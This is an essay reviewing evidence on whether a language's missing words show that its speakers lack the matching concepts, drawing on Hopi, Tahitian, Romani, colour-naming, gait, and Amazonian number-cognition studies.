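Whorf claimed in the 1930s that Hopi has no words, grammatical forms or expressions that refer directly to time. His claim about the vocabulary is false. Hill (2006), in *Words that are absent in particular languages*, gives two Hopi nouns that translate as "time", *taawa* in a sentence meaning "Time is really moving fast" and *qeni* in one meaning "There is still plenty of time for us". Ekkehart Malotki's *Hopi Time* (1983) had already covered the subject in more than 600 pages, including words for days, months and seasons as well as tense.

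Whorf's defenders say that he meant something narrower, that the Hopi do not picture time as a substance that comes in countable lengths. They could cite Hill's nouns as support, since *taawa* also means "sun" and *qeni* also means "space". But English speakers say that a meeting was long and that Christmas is close, and nobody infers that they confuse time with distance. The narrower claim may be true, but a list of words can neither establish nor refute it.

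### Sadness in Tahiti

The anthropologist Robert Levy watched and questioned people in the Society Islands in the early 1960s, and published *Tahitians* in 1973. Tahitian had words for severe grief and for lamentation, but he found no unambiguous word for sadness, longing or loneliness. People who had lost someone and looked sad to him said they felt heavy, tired or unwell, and might blame an illness or a spirit. By contrast, he counted 46 terms for anger.

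Levy called sadness "hypocognised" among Tahitians, meaning that the culture offered few words or ideas for understanding it, and anger "hypercognised". He did not conclude that Tahitians never felt sad, which makes his claim more careful than Snell's. In Levy's account, a loss still affects how people feel and behave, but they don't connect the feeling with the loss, so they have some marks of the concept and lack others.

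The weak point in Levy's argument is his judgment that the feeling was sadness. He based it on faces, behaviour and circumstances, and a critic could reply that a bereaved man who says he is tired may simply be tired. Levy's reading would gain support if the tiredness regularly followed separations and lifted when the missing person came home, but a dictionary could not show whether it did.

### Words that nobody looked up

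Many reports that a language lacks a word are false. Language Log's *No words, or too many* quotes the linguist Ian Hancock, who traced the history of one such report. In the nineteenth century Adriano Colocci wrote that the Roma had no more conception of property than of duty, and that "I have" was as foreign to them as "I ought". The criminologist Cesare Lombroso, citing Colocci, said that the Romani language had no word for "ought". This turned an insult about the Roma's character into a claim about their vocabulary, which then served as proof of the insult. Later writers, including the film director Erich von Stroheim in 1935 and a fantasy novelist in 1988, repeated that Romani has no words for "duty" or "possession". It has several for each, and dozens of Romani dictionaries exist, but apparently none of these writers checked one.

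Romani generally has no verb "to have", and its speakers say something closer to "there is a house to me". Russian speakers usually express possession in much the same way, and they understand ownership, so the missing verb doesn't show that Romani speakers lack the concept.

People who look only for a single word routinely miss such phrases. Jonathan Swift seems to have understood this in 1726. The talking horses in *Gulliver's Travels* have no word for lying, so they accuse Gulliver of having "said the Thing which was not". A Language Log reader adds a real case from the Roman poet Lucretius, who complained that Latin had no word for *homoeomeria*, a technical term of the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras, but said the idea was easy enough to explain and went on to explain it in Latin.

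Writers can also draw the same conclusion from opposite kinds of vocabulary. In 1893 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote that "inferior races" had words for particular trees but none for "tree", which he took as proof that they could not generalise. In the previous paragraph, he had taken the Kamchatka people's use of one term for both the sun and the moon as proof that they could not make distinctions. If both specific and general words count as evidence of a primitive mind, any vocabulary would support that conclusion, so the words are not evidence for it.

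Language Log's *'No word for X' archive* lists about sixty posts from 2004 to 2020 on claims that a language has no word for something. Mark Liberman, who compiled the archive, notes that people often say this just to stress that the thing is new to a place. When snow fell on a mountain in the United Arab Emirates in January 2009, for example, a lifelong resident said that the local dialect had no word for it. Standard Arabic has *thalj*, which covers both snow and ice. The remark was a reasonable way to stress that snow was new there, but it implies nothing about whether the residents could understand what snow was.

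### Originality before "originality"

The historian Quentin Skinner's *Language and Political Change* (1989; Russian translation 2005) gives the best-known example of a concept that came before its word. Near the start of *Paradise Lost* (1667), John Milton announces that he will pursue "things unattempted yet in prose or rhyme". Skinner takes this to show that Milton cared a great deal about originality, but he dates the word's entry into English to about a century after Milton's death. A historian who searched Milton's works for "originality" would not find it and might conclude that the idea didn't matter to him.

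Milton's line is very close to one the Italian poet Ariosto wrote more than a century earlier, and epic poets customarily boasted of novelty. This weakens the case that Milton prized originality as a modern poet might, but he could not have made even a conventional boast without some idea of doing what nobody had done before.

Skinner also argues that having a word doesn't guarantee having the concept. A community can keep confidently using terms such as "being" or "infinity" even if no coherent concept corresponds to them. Still, he says the surest sign that a group has consciously acquired a new concept is that it develops a vocabulary for discussing it. This claim is about groups and the concepts they hold consciously. A poet can express a concept in a phrase, but people who argue about something for years will probably settle on a name for it. A missing word is therefore better evidence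 about which concepts are absent from a public debate than about which are absent from one person's mind.

A historian needs to know when a word appeared, and that date often comes from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose editors built it from quotations that readers sent in. Armitage (1999), in *Answering the call*, explains that these quotations were an uneven sample. English seems to gain many new words in the 1590s because the readers combed through Spenser's *Faerie Queene*, and in the 1970s because they used the journal *Nature*. The dictionary's bibliography left out more than twenty thousand tracts from the 1640s and 1650s, when Milton wrote most of his political pamphlets. A first citation therefore shows only that the word existed by that date. Historical text used to train a language model has a similar problem, because it survives unevenly.

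### Better uses of an archive

A document can leave out something everybody knew about because its purpose didn't require mentioning it. Koselleck's *Social History and Begriffsgeschichte* gives the example of marriage in Germany. For centuries theologians and lawyers defined marriage in terms of children, property and mutual support. An encyclopedia of 1820 then celebrated marrying for love, using the newly coined word "love-marriage". Koselleck thinks it undeniable that couples had loved each other under the old rules, but the texts governing their marriages set out who could marry and on what terms, and never mention love. Diaries and letters would be better evidence, though far fewer survive from people who could barely write.

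Records of what people did can be evidence of their concepts where their words are missing. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2019) points out that many seventeenth-century Englishmen who knew nothing of Cicero spoke at meetings, held office and ran local affairs. A search for the classical vocabulary of citizenship would miss these men, but they would appear in parish and town records. A man who takes his turn in office and holds others to theirs has a good part of the concept of citizenship.

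Historians can also follow how people used a word in argument, which Skinner regards as the only history a concept can have. *How Historical Is Begriffsgeschichte?* (Schmidt, 1998) describes two cases. Between 1784 and 1795, German writers argued in print over the question "What is enlightenment?" Hegel, by contrast, took the existing term *bürgerliche Gesellschaft* (civil society), which had meant much the same as "state", and used it for something he sharply distinguished from the state, without announcing the change. Someone checking only for the presence of the term would find it before and after Hegel and miss the change.

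A computer can look for such shifts across far more text than anyone could read. In *On Concepts as Historical Forms*, De Bolla (2025) measures which words occur together in a large collection of eighteenth-century books and uses the patterns to trace how concepts changed. He admits that a firm distinction between a word's meaning and a concept is extremely difficult to maintain, but thinks it is worth supposing that one exists. The method can detect a concept that writers expressed in several ways. Like the dictionary, it can miss anything they had no occasion to write down.

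The most convincing evidence of a missing or different concept comes from texts that show the writer's reasoning. Euclid had a word for "one", but he defined a number as a multitude of units, which makes two the smallest number. In Book VII of the *Elements* he proves a result about numbers and then, six propositions later, proves what a modern reader would call the special case where one of the numbers is 1. He needed the second proof because one was not a number to him, which a list of Greek number words would not show.

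## Experiments that compare naming with sorting

Psychologists can study speakers' concepts with tasks that need no words. In the usual design, speakers of several languages name the same pictures, objects or film clips. The same people, or others from the same groups, then sort the items into piles or rate how alike they are, without being asked to name them. If a language's words reveal its speakers' concepts, people who name the items differently should also sort them differently. If people sort the items the same way despite using different names, a language's lack of a word is poor evidence that its speakers can't draw the distinction.

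The test works only where languages differ, and they differ in every domain that researchers have looked at closely. English speakers say "carry" if the person with the object is going somewhere and "hold" if not. Malt and Majid explain that Navajo speakers ignore this distinction and choose a verb by the kind of object and how the person supports it, such as in both arms or on the back. Each language lacks words that the other has, so anyone who inferred missing concepts from missing words would have to conclude that speakers of each language overlook something obvious to speakers of the other.

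### Bottles and jars

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1999, the psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues showed pictures of 60 household containers to speakers of English, Chinese and Argentinian Spanish. English speakers called 19 of the containers jars and 16 bottles. Chinese speakers used one word, *píng*, for 40 of them, while Spanish speakers called 28 of them *frasco* and divided the rest among 14 other names.

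When people judged how alike the containers were, the three groups largely agreed. In *Where are the Concepts*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues call the correspondence strong, despite "distinctly different naming patterns". A Chinese speaker who uses *píng* for both what English speakers call a bottle and what they call a jar apparently still sees how the two differ. In 2005, Ameel and colleagues found much the same among Belgian speakers of French and of Dutch, who presumably buy the same products.

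Malt and colleagues suggest that speakers of different languages could see containers alike and still name them very differently, because history largely determines which differences a language has words for. Languages borrow words from their neighbours, and new kinds of container arrive and need names in a different order in different places. The resulting names may have little to do with how today's speakers think.

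Studies in other domains have found similar results. Roberson and colleagues compared speakers of 17 languages and found that they grouped colours quite similarly, although they named them very differently. Korean and English speakers also differed less in how they remembered an object's position than in how they described it. But how people name things isn't always completely separate from how they judge them. In Mandarin, a classifier between a number and a noun assigns the noun to a broad class of things. Saalbach and Imai found that these classes didn't influence how Mandarin speakers judged objects in several tasks, but had a small influence in two others.

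### Walking, running and hopping

Gaits make a useful second case because people everywhere can walk, run, hop and skip, even if they keep different objects in their kitchens. Malt and colleagues filmed an American student moving in 36 ways, in clips of three or four seconds. They asked native speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese, mostly students, what the woman was doing. They took the most common word for each clip as its name if at least 30% of speakers used it.

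English and Dutch speakers produced more names than Spanish and Japanese speakers did. Not every clip had an agreed name in every language; Japanese speakers, for example, had none for running in place. But people's full answers contained the distinctions that the word lists left out, so the missing name doesn't show that the Japanese lack a concept that Americans have. Speakers of all four languages added phrases to say that the woman was staying on the spot. Spanish speakers, who use *saltar* for both hopping and jumping, often said whether she was on one foot or two.

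Malt and colleagues then counted how many speakers of a language gave the same name to both clips in each of the 630 possible pairs of the 36 clips. This count picks up partial resemblance. Most English speakers might say "walk" for one clip and "stroll" for another, but if a few say "walk" for both, the two clips probably look somewhat alike. The counts for any two languages correlated at 0.65 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the languages had a good deal in common that the lists of names did not show.

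The researchers next turned the counts into maps, on which clips lie close together if speakers often gave them the same name. One axis was much the same in all four languages. It ran from gaits like walking, in which the legs swing like pendulums and one foot is always on the ground, to gaits like running and hopping, in which the body hits the ground and rebounds. But the groupings on the maps differed between languages. English grouped running with the pendulum gaits, and Spanish grouped walking backwards and several kinds of march with the rebounding ones.

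Pooling the names from all four languages gave a cleaner map. The two kinds of movement separated, except for one clip of trotting in which the woman bounced but hardly left the ground. Running formed its own group among the rebounding gaits, and the second axis went roughly from slow and gentle to fast and aggressive. None of the four languages had words that matched these groups directly, so the word list from any one language would not have shown them.

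Malt and colleagues argue that a map made from names can only reveal shared patterns that already exist. That is a little generous, because someone still has to interpret the map's axes. Their interpretation is plausible because biomechanics researchers independently make the same distinction between pendulum and rebounding gaits. Malt et al. (2014) also report, from a fuller analysis of the clips, that what the four languages had in common mostly followed how physically similar the movements looked. Still, a map made from names does not replace asking people to sort the clips.

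### Objections to sorting

Sorting may not measure concepts either. Malt and colleagues concede that the piles depend on what the task leads people to attend to, and they doubt that any single task could settle what the concepts in a domain are. Two people might put the same containers together because they look alike, yet have different ideas of what the containers are for. Of the five marks of a concept, sorting mainly tests whether people can tell cases apart, and it gives little evidence of what they infer or how they act. A better test would be to ask people which container they would use for soup and which for olive oil. Malt and colleagues predict that people who don't name bottles and jars separately would still notice which suits which contents. The prediction is probably right, but it is not an experimental result.

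Names are a poor measure of inference. A beach chair is light and an armchair is heavy, so a person who inferred an object's weight from the word "chair" would often be wrong.

The other common objection is that people name the items silently while they sort. The psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a participant who has to pair up two of three similar colour chips without being told how. The participant reasons that he would probably call two of them green and the third blue, so he pairs those two. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, quote this passage and accept that the objection is a problem for studies based on similarity judgments.

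Silent naming is a much bigger problem for some results than for others. It could make speakers of different languages sort differently even if they see the items the same way. But it cannot easily explain why groups with different names produced similar piles. If the people judging the containers had been silently naming them, their judgments should have differed more than they did.

When differences in naming accompany differences in sorting, the words may not be the cause. Malt and Majid point out that a cultural practice could shape both the vocabulary and the way people think. This possibility matters a great deal when asking whether language influences thought, but less when inferring concepts from words, because a word could be a reliable sign of a concept whichever came first.

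### Babies and tight fits

Five-month-old babies have no words to use silently. In *Conceptual precursors to language* (2004), Hespos and Spelke tested them on the distinction between tight and loose fit, which Korean speakers mark and English speakers usually don't. In English, a cassette goes *in* its case and an apple *in* a bowl, while a ring goes *on* a finger and a cup *on* a table. Korean speakers use one verb, *kkita*, for the cassette and the ring, because both fit tightly. They use *nehta* for putting something loosely into a container and *nohta* for setting it loosely on a surface.

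The babies came from English-speaking homes. Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought* (2004) describes the method, which relies on babies looking at something new until it bores them. The researchers put cylinders into or onto containers that fitted them tightly or loosely, and repeated this until the babies looked away. They then showed other objects with a tight or a loose fit. The change held the babies' attention for a while, but American college students did not notice it. According to *Conceptual precursors to language*, the babies also divided a continuous range of such actions into tight and loose, as Korean adults do. Hespos and Spelke link this sensitivity to an understanding, shared by other animals, of how objects behave.

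A baby who looks longer has registered a difference. That is only one sign of having a concept, but it is the relevant one here, and the babies showed it without knowing a word for the difference in any language.

The adults' results are harder to interpret. Hespos and Spelke note that English and Korean speakers also differ on sorting tasks that involve these actions, in line with their languages, so sorting does vary with naming here. English speakers still have the concept of a tight fit, since they can describe one, such as a jar lid's, when it matters to them. The students missed the change when nobody had told them to look for it, so the experiment measured what they noticed unprompted. Years of speaking a language that seldom requires the distinction may have made them less likely to attend to it.

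### Russian blues

Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. Winawer and colleagues tested whether this affects how quickly people can tell shades apart. On each trial, a person saw three blue squares, one above the other two, and had to say which of the lower two exactly matched the top one. Because there was a right answer and the squares stayed on the screen until the person responded, participants had little to remember and no tie to break by thinking of names. The analysis covered 20 shades and 21 speakers each of Russian and English.

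After the main task, the Russian speakers sorted the shades into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and the English speakers sorted them into light blue and dark blue. English has no separate basic words for the two colours, but both groups put the boundary in almost the same place, at shade 8.7 on average for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers. The English speakers were right on 96.5% of the matching trials, and the Russian speakers on 95.7%.

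The groups differed in their speed. These are the Russian speakers' average times when the two lower squares were close in shade:

| Second task | Shades on opposite sides of the boundary | Shades on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 ms | 1,288 ms |
| Remembering a spatial pattern | 1,162 ms | 1,270 ms |
| Silently rehearsing digits | 1,325 ms | 1,260 ms |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when one shade was *goluboy* and the other *siniy* than when both shades had the same name. The advantage disappeared when they rehearsed digits, which occupies the inner voice, but remained when they held a pattern in mind. English speakers had no such advantage in any condition, and Russian speakers had none when the shades were further apart. Winawer and colleagues concluded that the Russian words helped during the task itself.

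However, with similar shades and no second task, the Russians were less accurate when the shades fell on opposite sides of the boundary (87%) than when they fell on the same side (93%). People who answer faster and make more mistakes may be hurrying. Winawer and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation of their results, but the lower accuracy fits poorly with the claim that the boundary makes shades easier to tell apart.

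### Attempts to repeat the result

*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) used the same matching task and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the Russian blues. The first experiment compared 17 native Russian speakers with 18 English-speaking students of various first languages, using 15 of the original 20 shades and more trials for each pair. In a second experiment, Russian speakers were faster across the boundary between *goluboy* and green, so the method could detect such an advantage.

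The Russian boundary was also less fixed than the earlier study suggested. Russian speakers switched from one word to the other more sharply than English speakers switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". But the Russian speakers moved their boundary towards the lighter end when the researchers showed more of the lighter shades, and towards the darker end when they showed more of the darker shades.

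Martinovic and colleagues think the original result may have come from the dark shades. Against a light background, two dark blues are harder to tell apart than two light ones separated by the same amount of light. Winawer and colleagues ran only four trials per pair and averaged over pairs, so slow responses to dark pairs could have raised the same-side average and made responses to pairs that cross the boundary look fast by comparison. The effect would be larger in a slow group, and the Russians were about 150 milliseconds slower overall. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why rehearsing digits removed the advantage, since dark pairs should still be hard to tell apart during rehearsal. The first experiment in 2020 repeated only the condition without a second task, so it could not test the effect of rehearsing digits.

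Other studies of colour have mixed results. Martinovic and colleagues review studies of the smallest difference in colour that people can see, which generally find that people are no better at telling colours apart at the boundaries between named colours. Korean speakers showed no improvement at a boundary particular to Korean, but they did respond better across it when the difference was easy to see. Researchers also failed to reproduce a once-celebrated finding that named boundaries matter more on the right side of the visual field, which sends its signals first to the brain's left hemisphere, where most people process language.

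Greek speakers also have two words for blue, *ghalazio* and *ble*. Brain recordings in an experiment by Thierry and colleagues (abstract in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*) showed greater and faster discrimination between the two blues in Greek speakers than in English speakers. According to *Language and Color Perception*, the difference appeared in a signal called the visual mismatch negativity, which was smaller in English speakers. The brain produces this signal when something in a repeated sequence changes, even if the person isn't attending to it, so deliberate naming is an unlikely explanation.

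*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, a simulation study published in January 2026, offers one account of how two words could have such an effect. It compares artificial networks built to resemble parts of the brain, some given the two Russian terms for blue and others the single English one. The Russian networks' responses to the two blues differed more, with an average dissimilarity of 11.9, against 7.9 for the English networks. For two greens, which share one name in both languages, the scores were nearly identical. This makes the effect plausible in principle, but experiments on Russian speakers would be needed to show whether their brains do the same.

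### What verbal interference can establish

If two groups differ on a task that seems to need no words, the cause might be long practice that has permanently changed what they see, or it might be silent naming during the task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains how to separate the two by adding a second task that keeps the inner voice busy. This should remove an effect of silent naming but not one of long practice. A word may come to mind even when the person isn't trying to use it.

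The method works only if the second task blocks naming and little else. Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, tested two such tasks while people tracked moving colours. Memorising eight digits did not affect the advantage for colours with different names, but memorising colour words reduced it. The researchers concluded that people were using colour labels. If so, rehearsing digits does not always stop silent naming, and an effect that survives it could still depend on words. Memorising colour words may block too much, because someone repeating "green" is also thinking about green, which may interfere with seeing the colour as well as naming it.

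Words affect memory more reliably than they affect what people can see. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which people look at a colour and, shortly afterwards, pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different names in Berinmo, but not when only their English names differ. According to Pinker, a person who remembers both a colour's look and its name has two chances of getting it right. On that account, someone without the word can see the colour equally well but has one less way to remember it.

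### How much a missing single word counts

For distinctions that people can see or handle, these experiments suggest that the likelihood ratio from Bayes' theorem is close to 1. Speakers who can draw such a distinction often have no single word for it, such as the English speakers who divided the blues at shade 8.6 and the Japanese speakers who described running in place. A missing word alone is therefore little evidence about whether speakers have the concept, but it might be reasonable to expect them to be slower on a hard comparison, to remember the items less well, or to overlook the difference until someone points it out.

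The same confidence would not be justified for concepts that people cannot learn by looking. A sorting experiment needs items that can be shown on a table or screen, and participants can usually see how those items differ even without a word for the difference. Exact number, Carey's main example, is different because nobody can see at a glance that one heap holds eleven stones and another twelve.

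## People without words for exact numbers or for beliefs

A few languages have no words for exact numbers above five, and one seems to have no exact number words at all. Studying their speakers is the best available way to test Carey's prediction that people who have never learned to count will lack the concept of exactly eleven. An English speaker with no single word for *tiáowèipǐn* can make up a phrase for it, but someone with no number words has very little to build a phrase for "eleven" from.

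### Matching spools of thread

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, described their language as having words for roughly one, for two and for many. He tested seven people, though four men provided most of the data. In the easiest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked participants to lay out the same number. They were right about 75% of the time, even for the longest rows. They did much worse when the row pointed away from them or when they saw the objects for only a second. Their average answers were still almost exactly right, which suggests that they understood the task and were estimating. Gordon called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

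Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first tested the vocabulary by adding spools of thread one at a time, from one to ten, and asking six people how many there were. Everyone used *hói*, which Gordon had translated as "one", for a single spool. When the researchers started at ten and took spools away, some of the four people they asked used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore probably means "few" or "fewer", and the language apparently has no word even for "one".

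The researchers then gave 14 adults a series of matching tasks. In each, the participant had to put out as many balloons as there were spools.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even row beside the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
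| Dropped one by one into a cup (nine participants) | 12 of 36 |

When the spools are in a row beside the balloons, a person can put one balloon next to each spool until the spools run out, without remembering anything or knowing the total. If the spools are hidden or point away from her, she has to keep track of the quantity across time or space. An English speaker would do this by counting, but the Pirahã had no words to count with and no practice in tracking quantities with their fingers or eyes, so they estimated.

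The size of their errors fits this explanation. For the hidden row, the standard deviation of the answers was about 15% of the number of spools. If estimates with that spread follow a bell curve, they will be exactly right about 60% of the time for four spools and 26% of the time for ten. The overall score of 43% is roughly what estimation alone would produce. Gordon also found a 15% spread and noted that American college students' estimates vary by about the same amount.

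Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand what an exact match is, and that number words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of quantities. They suspected that Gordon's batteries rolled on an uneven surface, which would explain the errors on his easiest task. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated that task in 2012 and again found errors with more than three objects. They suggested that the people in Frank's 2008 study did better because Madora had earlier taught invented number words in their village. If so, it is odd that none of them used those words when Frank's team asked how many spools there were.

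The near-perfect score may also be weaker evidence than Frank and colleagues think. The experimenters had demonstrated the task by placing balloons directly in front of spools, and copying this would produce an exact match without any thought about quantity. Frank and colleagues accept that the participants never had to represent the total. They argue only that the participants understood that one balloon too many or too few would be wrong.

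### Number words without counting

The Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have number words up to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 of them on a laptop, along with ten French speakers for comparison. When the screen showed five dots, the Mundurukú used their word for five only 28% of the time. They also used it for six to nine dots. The word can be translated as "one hand" or "a handful", and "a handful" seems closer to how they use it.

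They did well on tasks that needed only an estimate. When choosing the larger of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots, even the youngest children were right 70.5% of the time. Participants also judged whether two clouds together outnumbered a third about as precisely as the French speakers did. In an exact subtraction task, they saw some dots removed from a set of up to eight and pointed to the number left, which was always zero, one or two. They made almost no mistakes when the set started with fewer than four dots. When it started with eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

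The Mundurukú had a way to express every answer in the subtraction task, so missing words for the answers can't explain their errors. Pica and colleagues think they mainly lack a counting routine. A child who counts pairs each object with one word in a fixed order, and eventually realises that the last word gives the size of the whole set. The Mundurukú don't recite their number words in order, and they don't use their word for five to mean exactly five. Someone who found that word in a dictionary might therefore credit them with a concept they don't use it to express.

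### Adults who use money but cannot count

The Pirahã differ from Europeans in much besides vocabulary. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* mentions that they don't use money or units of measurement or keep track of people's ages. They may care less about exact quantities. To separate the effects of culture from those of vocabulary, researchers need to study people who have no number words but live among people who count.

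Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four such people in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. They are homesigners, deaf people who can't hear enough to learn Spanish, have never learned a sign language and communicate with their own gestures. They have paid jobs. All four could identify coins and notes and compare their values, and three did better than chance on every money task, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. They also hold up fingers to indicate numbers, though not always the right ones. One held up nine fingers when retelling a story about ten sheep.

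On cards showing up to three things, the homesigners always held up the right number of fingers. Above three, they were right on 44% of cards with unlimited time and on 31% with only a second or two. The researchers tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and two deaf people fluent in American Sign Language. Both groups did well with unlimited time because they counted. With only a glance, the hearing group got 34% right, about the same as the homesigners. People who certainly have the concept "nine" therefore do little better than homesigners when they cannot count, so failing the task at a glance is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept.

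Another test examined whether the homesigners knew that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put between three and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers for that number. When she then stirred the objects, left them alone, or took one out and put it back, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When she removed one object or doubled the number, they never repeated it and usually changed it in the right direction. This test supports the claim that people can understand exact quantity without number words better than the row of spools does, because nobody had shown the homesigners a procedure that would give the right answer.

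They still could not reliably work out what the new number was. When they had to match sets of more than three, by sight or touch, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 91% for the unschooled hearing group and 94% for the signers. They sometimes used their fingers to keep track of objects they could see, which kept their errors small. But none of them did this when the experimenter knocked on their fists and asked for the same number of knocks back, which is when it would have helped most.

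The homesigners handled money every day and lived among people who count, but they still did not develop exact numbers above three. However, they lack a whole language, not only number words. According to *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025), deaf children with late or interrupted access to language have trouble even with small quantities, which babies can represent before they know any words. Growing up without language may therefore affect a person's grasp of number beyond the effect of lacking number words.

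### How far Tsimane' adults can count

The Tsimane' are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon. Their language has a full set of number words, but some adults know only the first few. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) could therefore compare 30 adults who share a language and a culture. Half could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half past 40.

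Young (2022), in *We're only able to mentally represent an exact number*, describes the main task, in which participants had to match a line of pebbles that pointed away from them. The better counters started with ten pebbles, and the others with two fewer than the highest number they could count to. The researchers added two pebbles after a correct answer and took one away after a wrong one. They then estimated where each person had switched from exact matching to estimation. The better counters switched at 28 pebbles on average. The others switched at seven on average, and none switched above 11. All but one of the 30 participants switched at or below the highest number they could count to.

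This is the most persuasive of the number studies, because vocabulary predicts individual performance within a single population. It also shows that reciting the words isn't enough, since some people switched well below their highest count. But the study didn't randomly assign Tsimane' people to learn number words, and those who trade more may both get more practice with exact quantities and learn to count further. Schooling doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Procedures and principles of number*, Pitt, Schneider and colleagues found that how far Tsimane' people could count predicted how well they understood the principles of counting, while age and schooling did not reliably predict it.

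The Awetý, a community of about 365 people in Brazil, provide another check on whether culture explains the results. They mostly barter, have no words for weeks or months and get little formal teaching in mathematics. An earlier description of their language listed five or perhaps ten number words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found exactly 20, based on hands and feet; the expression for 20 means "our feet are complete". Twelve speakers matched rows of up to 20 wooden blocks with about 97% accuracy, and matched series of knocks, presented in random order, with 87.5% accuracy. Brazilian Portuguese speakers scored about 98 to 99% on the blocks and 93% on the knocks. These groups are too small to show that the two populations are equally good, but the Awetý do handle exact numbers with little use of money or formal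 teaching in mathematics. The researchers did not test them above 20, where the Tsimane' results would predict errors.

### Australian children who don't count

Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008), in *Numerical thought with and without words*, drew the opposite conclusion from work with children. Of these children, 20 spoke Warlpiri, 12 Anindilyakwa and 13 English, according to 6abc's *Researchers say numbers aren't needed to count*. Warlpiri has very few number words. Anindilyakwa has words for some numbers up to 20, but people learn them only in adolescence. The children had to remember how many counters they had seen, match numbers across sight and sound, and add. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that the three groups did equally well.

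The Melbourne children relied on language, while the Indigenous children used spatial strategies. Butterworth and Reeve examined this difference further in *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks*. A child who puts each counter back where she saw it can get the number right without knowing what it is, much as a Pirahã adult can match a row of spools. Sounds have no layout to copy, so the children's success in matching them is harder to explain this way.

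Edward Gibson, who worked on both the Pirahã and the Tsimane' studies, told 6abc that the results don't support the conclusion that understanding exact numbers is independent of language. In *Counting on language and cognition*, the linguist Felicity Meakins asked whether Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa children aged five to seven had already encountered English counting at school. If they had, the study did not test children without number words. The comparison group is also a problem because the youngest English-speaking children were still learning to count and may have gained little from the number words they knew. The study gives good reason to doubt that children need number words for every exact task, but it is weak evidence that adults could handle exact numbers in the teens without them.

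### What number words add

Gordon thinks people without number words cannot have the concept of an exact number above three, while Frank and colleagues think the words only help people keep track of exact numbers. Much of this disagreement comes from treating two concepts as one. The more general concept is that a collection has an exact number, which changes when someone adds or removes a single thing. The homesigners have that concept, so number words do not create it. The other is the concept of a particular number, such as nine. In these studies, no adult without a counting system could reliably tell nine from ten once the objects were out of sight.

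Calling number words a memory aid understates that second failure. A person who forgets a telephone number still knows what a telephone number is. But someone who can never keep nine apart from ten for more than a moment can't add to nine, compare it with yesterday's nine or conclude that nine people will need nine bowls. She has very little of the concept "nine", by the marks of a concept described earlier. For particular large numbers, having the concept mostly consists of having learned to use the number words, and Carey's theory fits the evidence quite well.

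Symbols other than words can also represent exact numbers. Young points out that patterns of beads on an abacus can represent enormous numbers. Tally marks would also work, and the homesigners' fingers might have worked if they had used them as a fixed sequence. So before concluding that people without a word for a number lack the concept of that number, an observer needs to check whether they use other symbols for it.

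Culture probably explains why some languages have number words and others do not, since people who never need to count to 30 have little reason to invent a word for it. But it explains the test results less well. The homesigners failed even though they lived in a culture that uses numbers, which suggests that the culture is not enough without the words. The Awetý, who have number words but little commerce or schooling, mostly succeeded. None of these studies compared the same adults before and after they learned to count. A similar comparison was possible in Nicaragua, but for words about beliefs rather than numbers.

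### Signs for thinking and knowing

Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a sign language in the late 1970s, after new schools brought them together. The first pupils learned a rudimentary version, and younger children later made it richer. Unlike the homesigners, both groups had a language, but the older signers grew up with few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

In 2009 the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* that this group also had trouble understanding false beliefs. Their test required very little language. As Scientific American describes it, a series of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then picks the last picture, in which the first boy comes back and looks either under the bed or in the new place. Someone who understands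 that the boy has a false belief should choose the bed. Signers of the richer language were more likely to choose it. The older signers mostly failed, even though they were adults who must have seen other people make mistakes for decades.

Over the next two years the older signers spent time with the younger ones, learned more signs for mental states, and did better on the test. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* reports that this contact was enough for them to talk about thoughts and pass the test. Their improvement makes it much less likely that they had failed because of a lasting difference between the two groups. However, the groups were small, and the older signers had gained conversation as well as vocabulary. They may have learned about beliefs more from what people told them about their plans and mistakes than from the particular signs.

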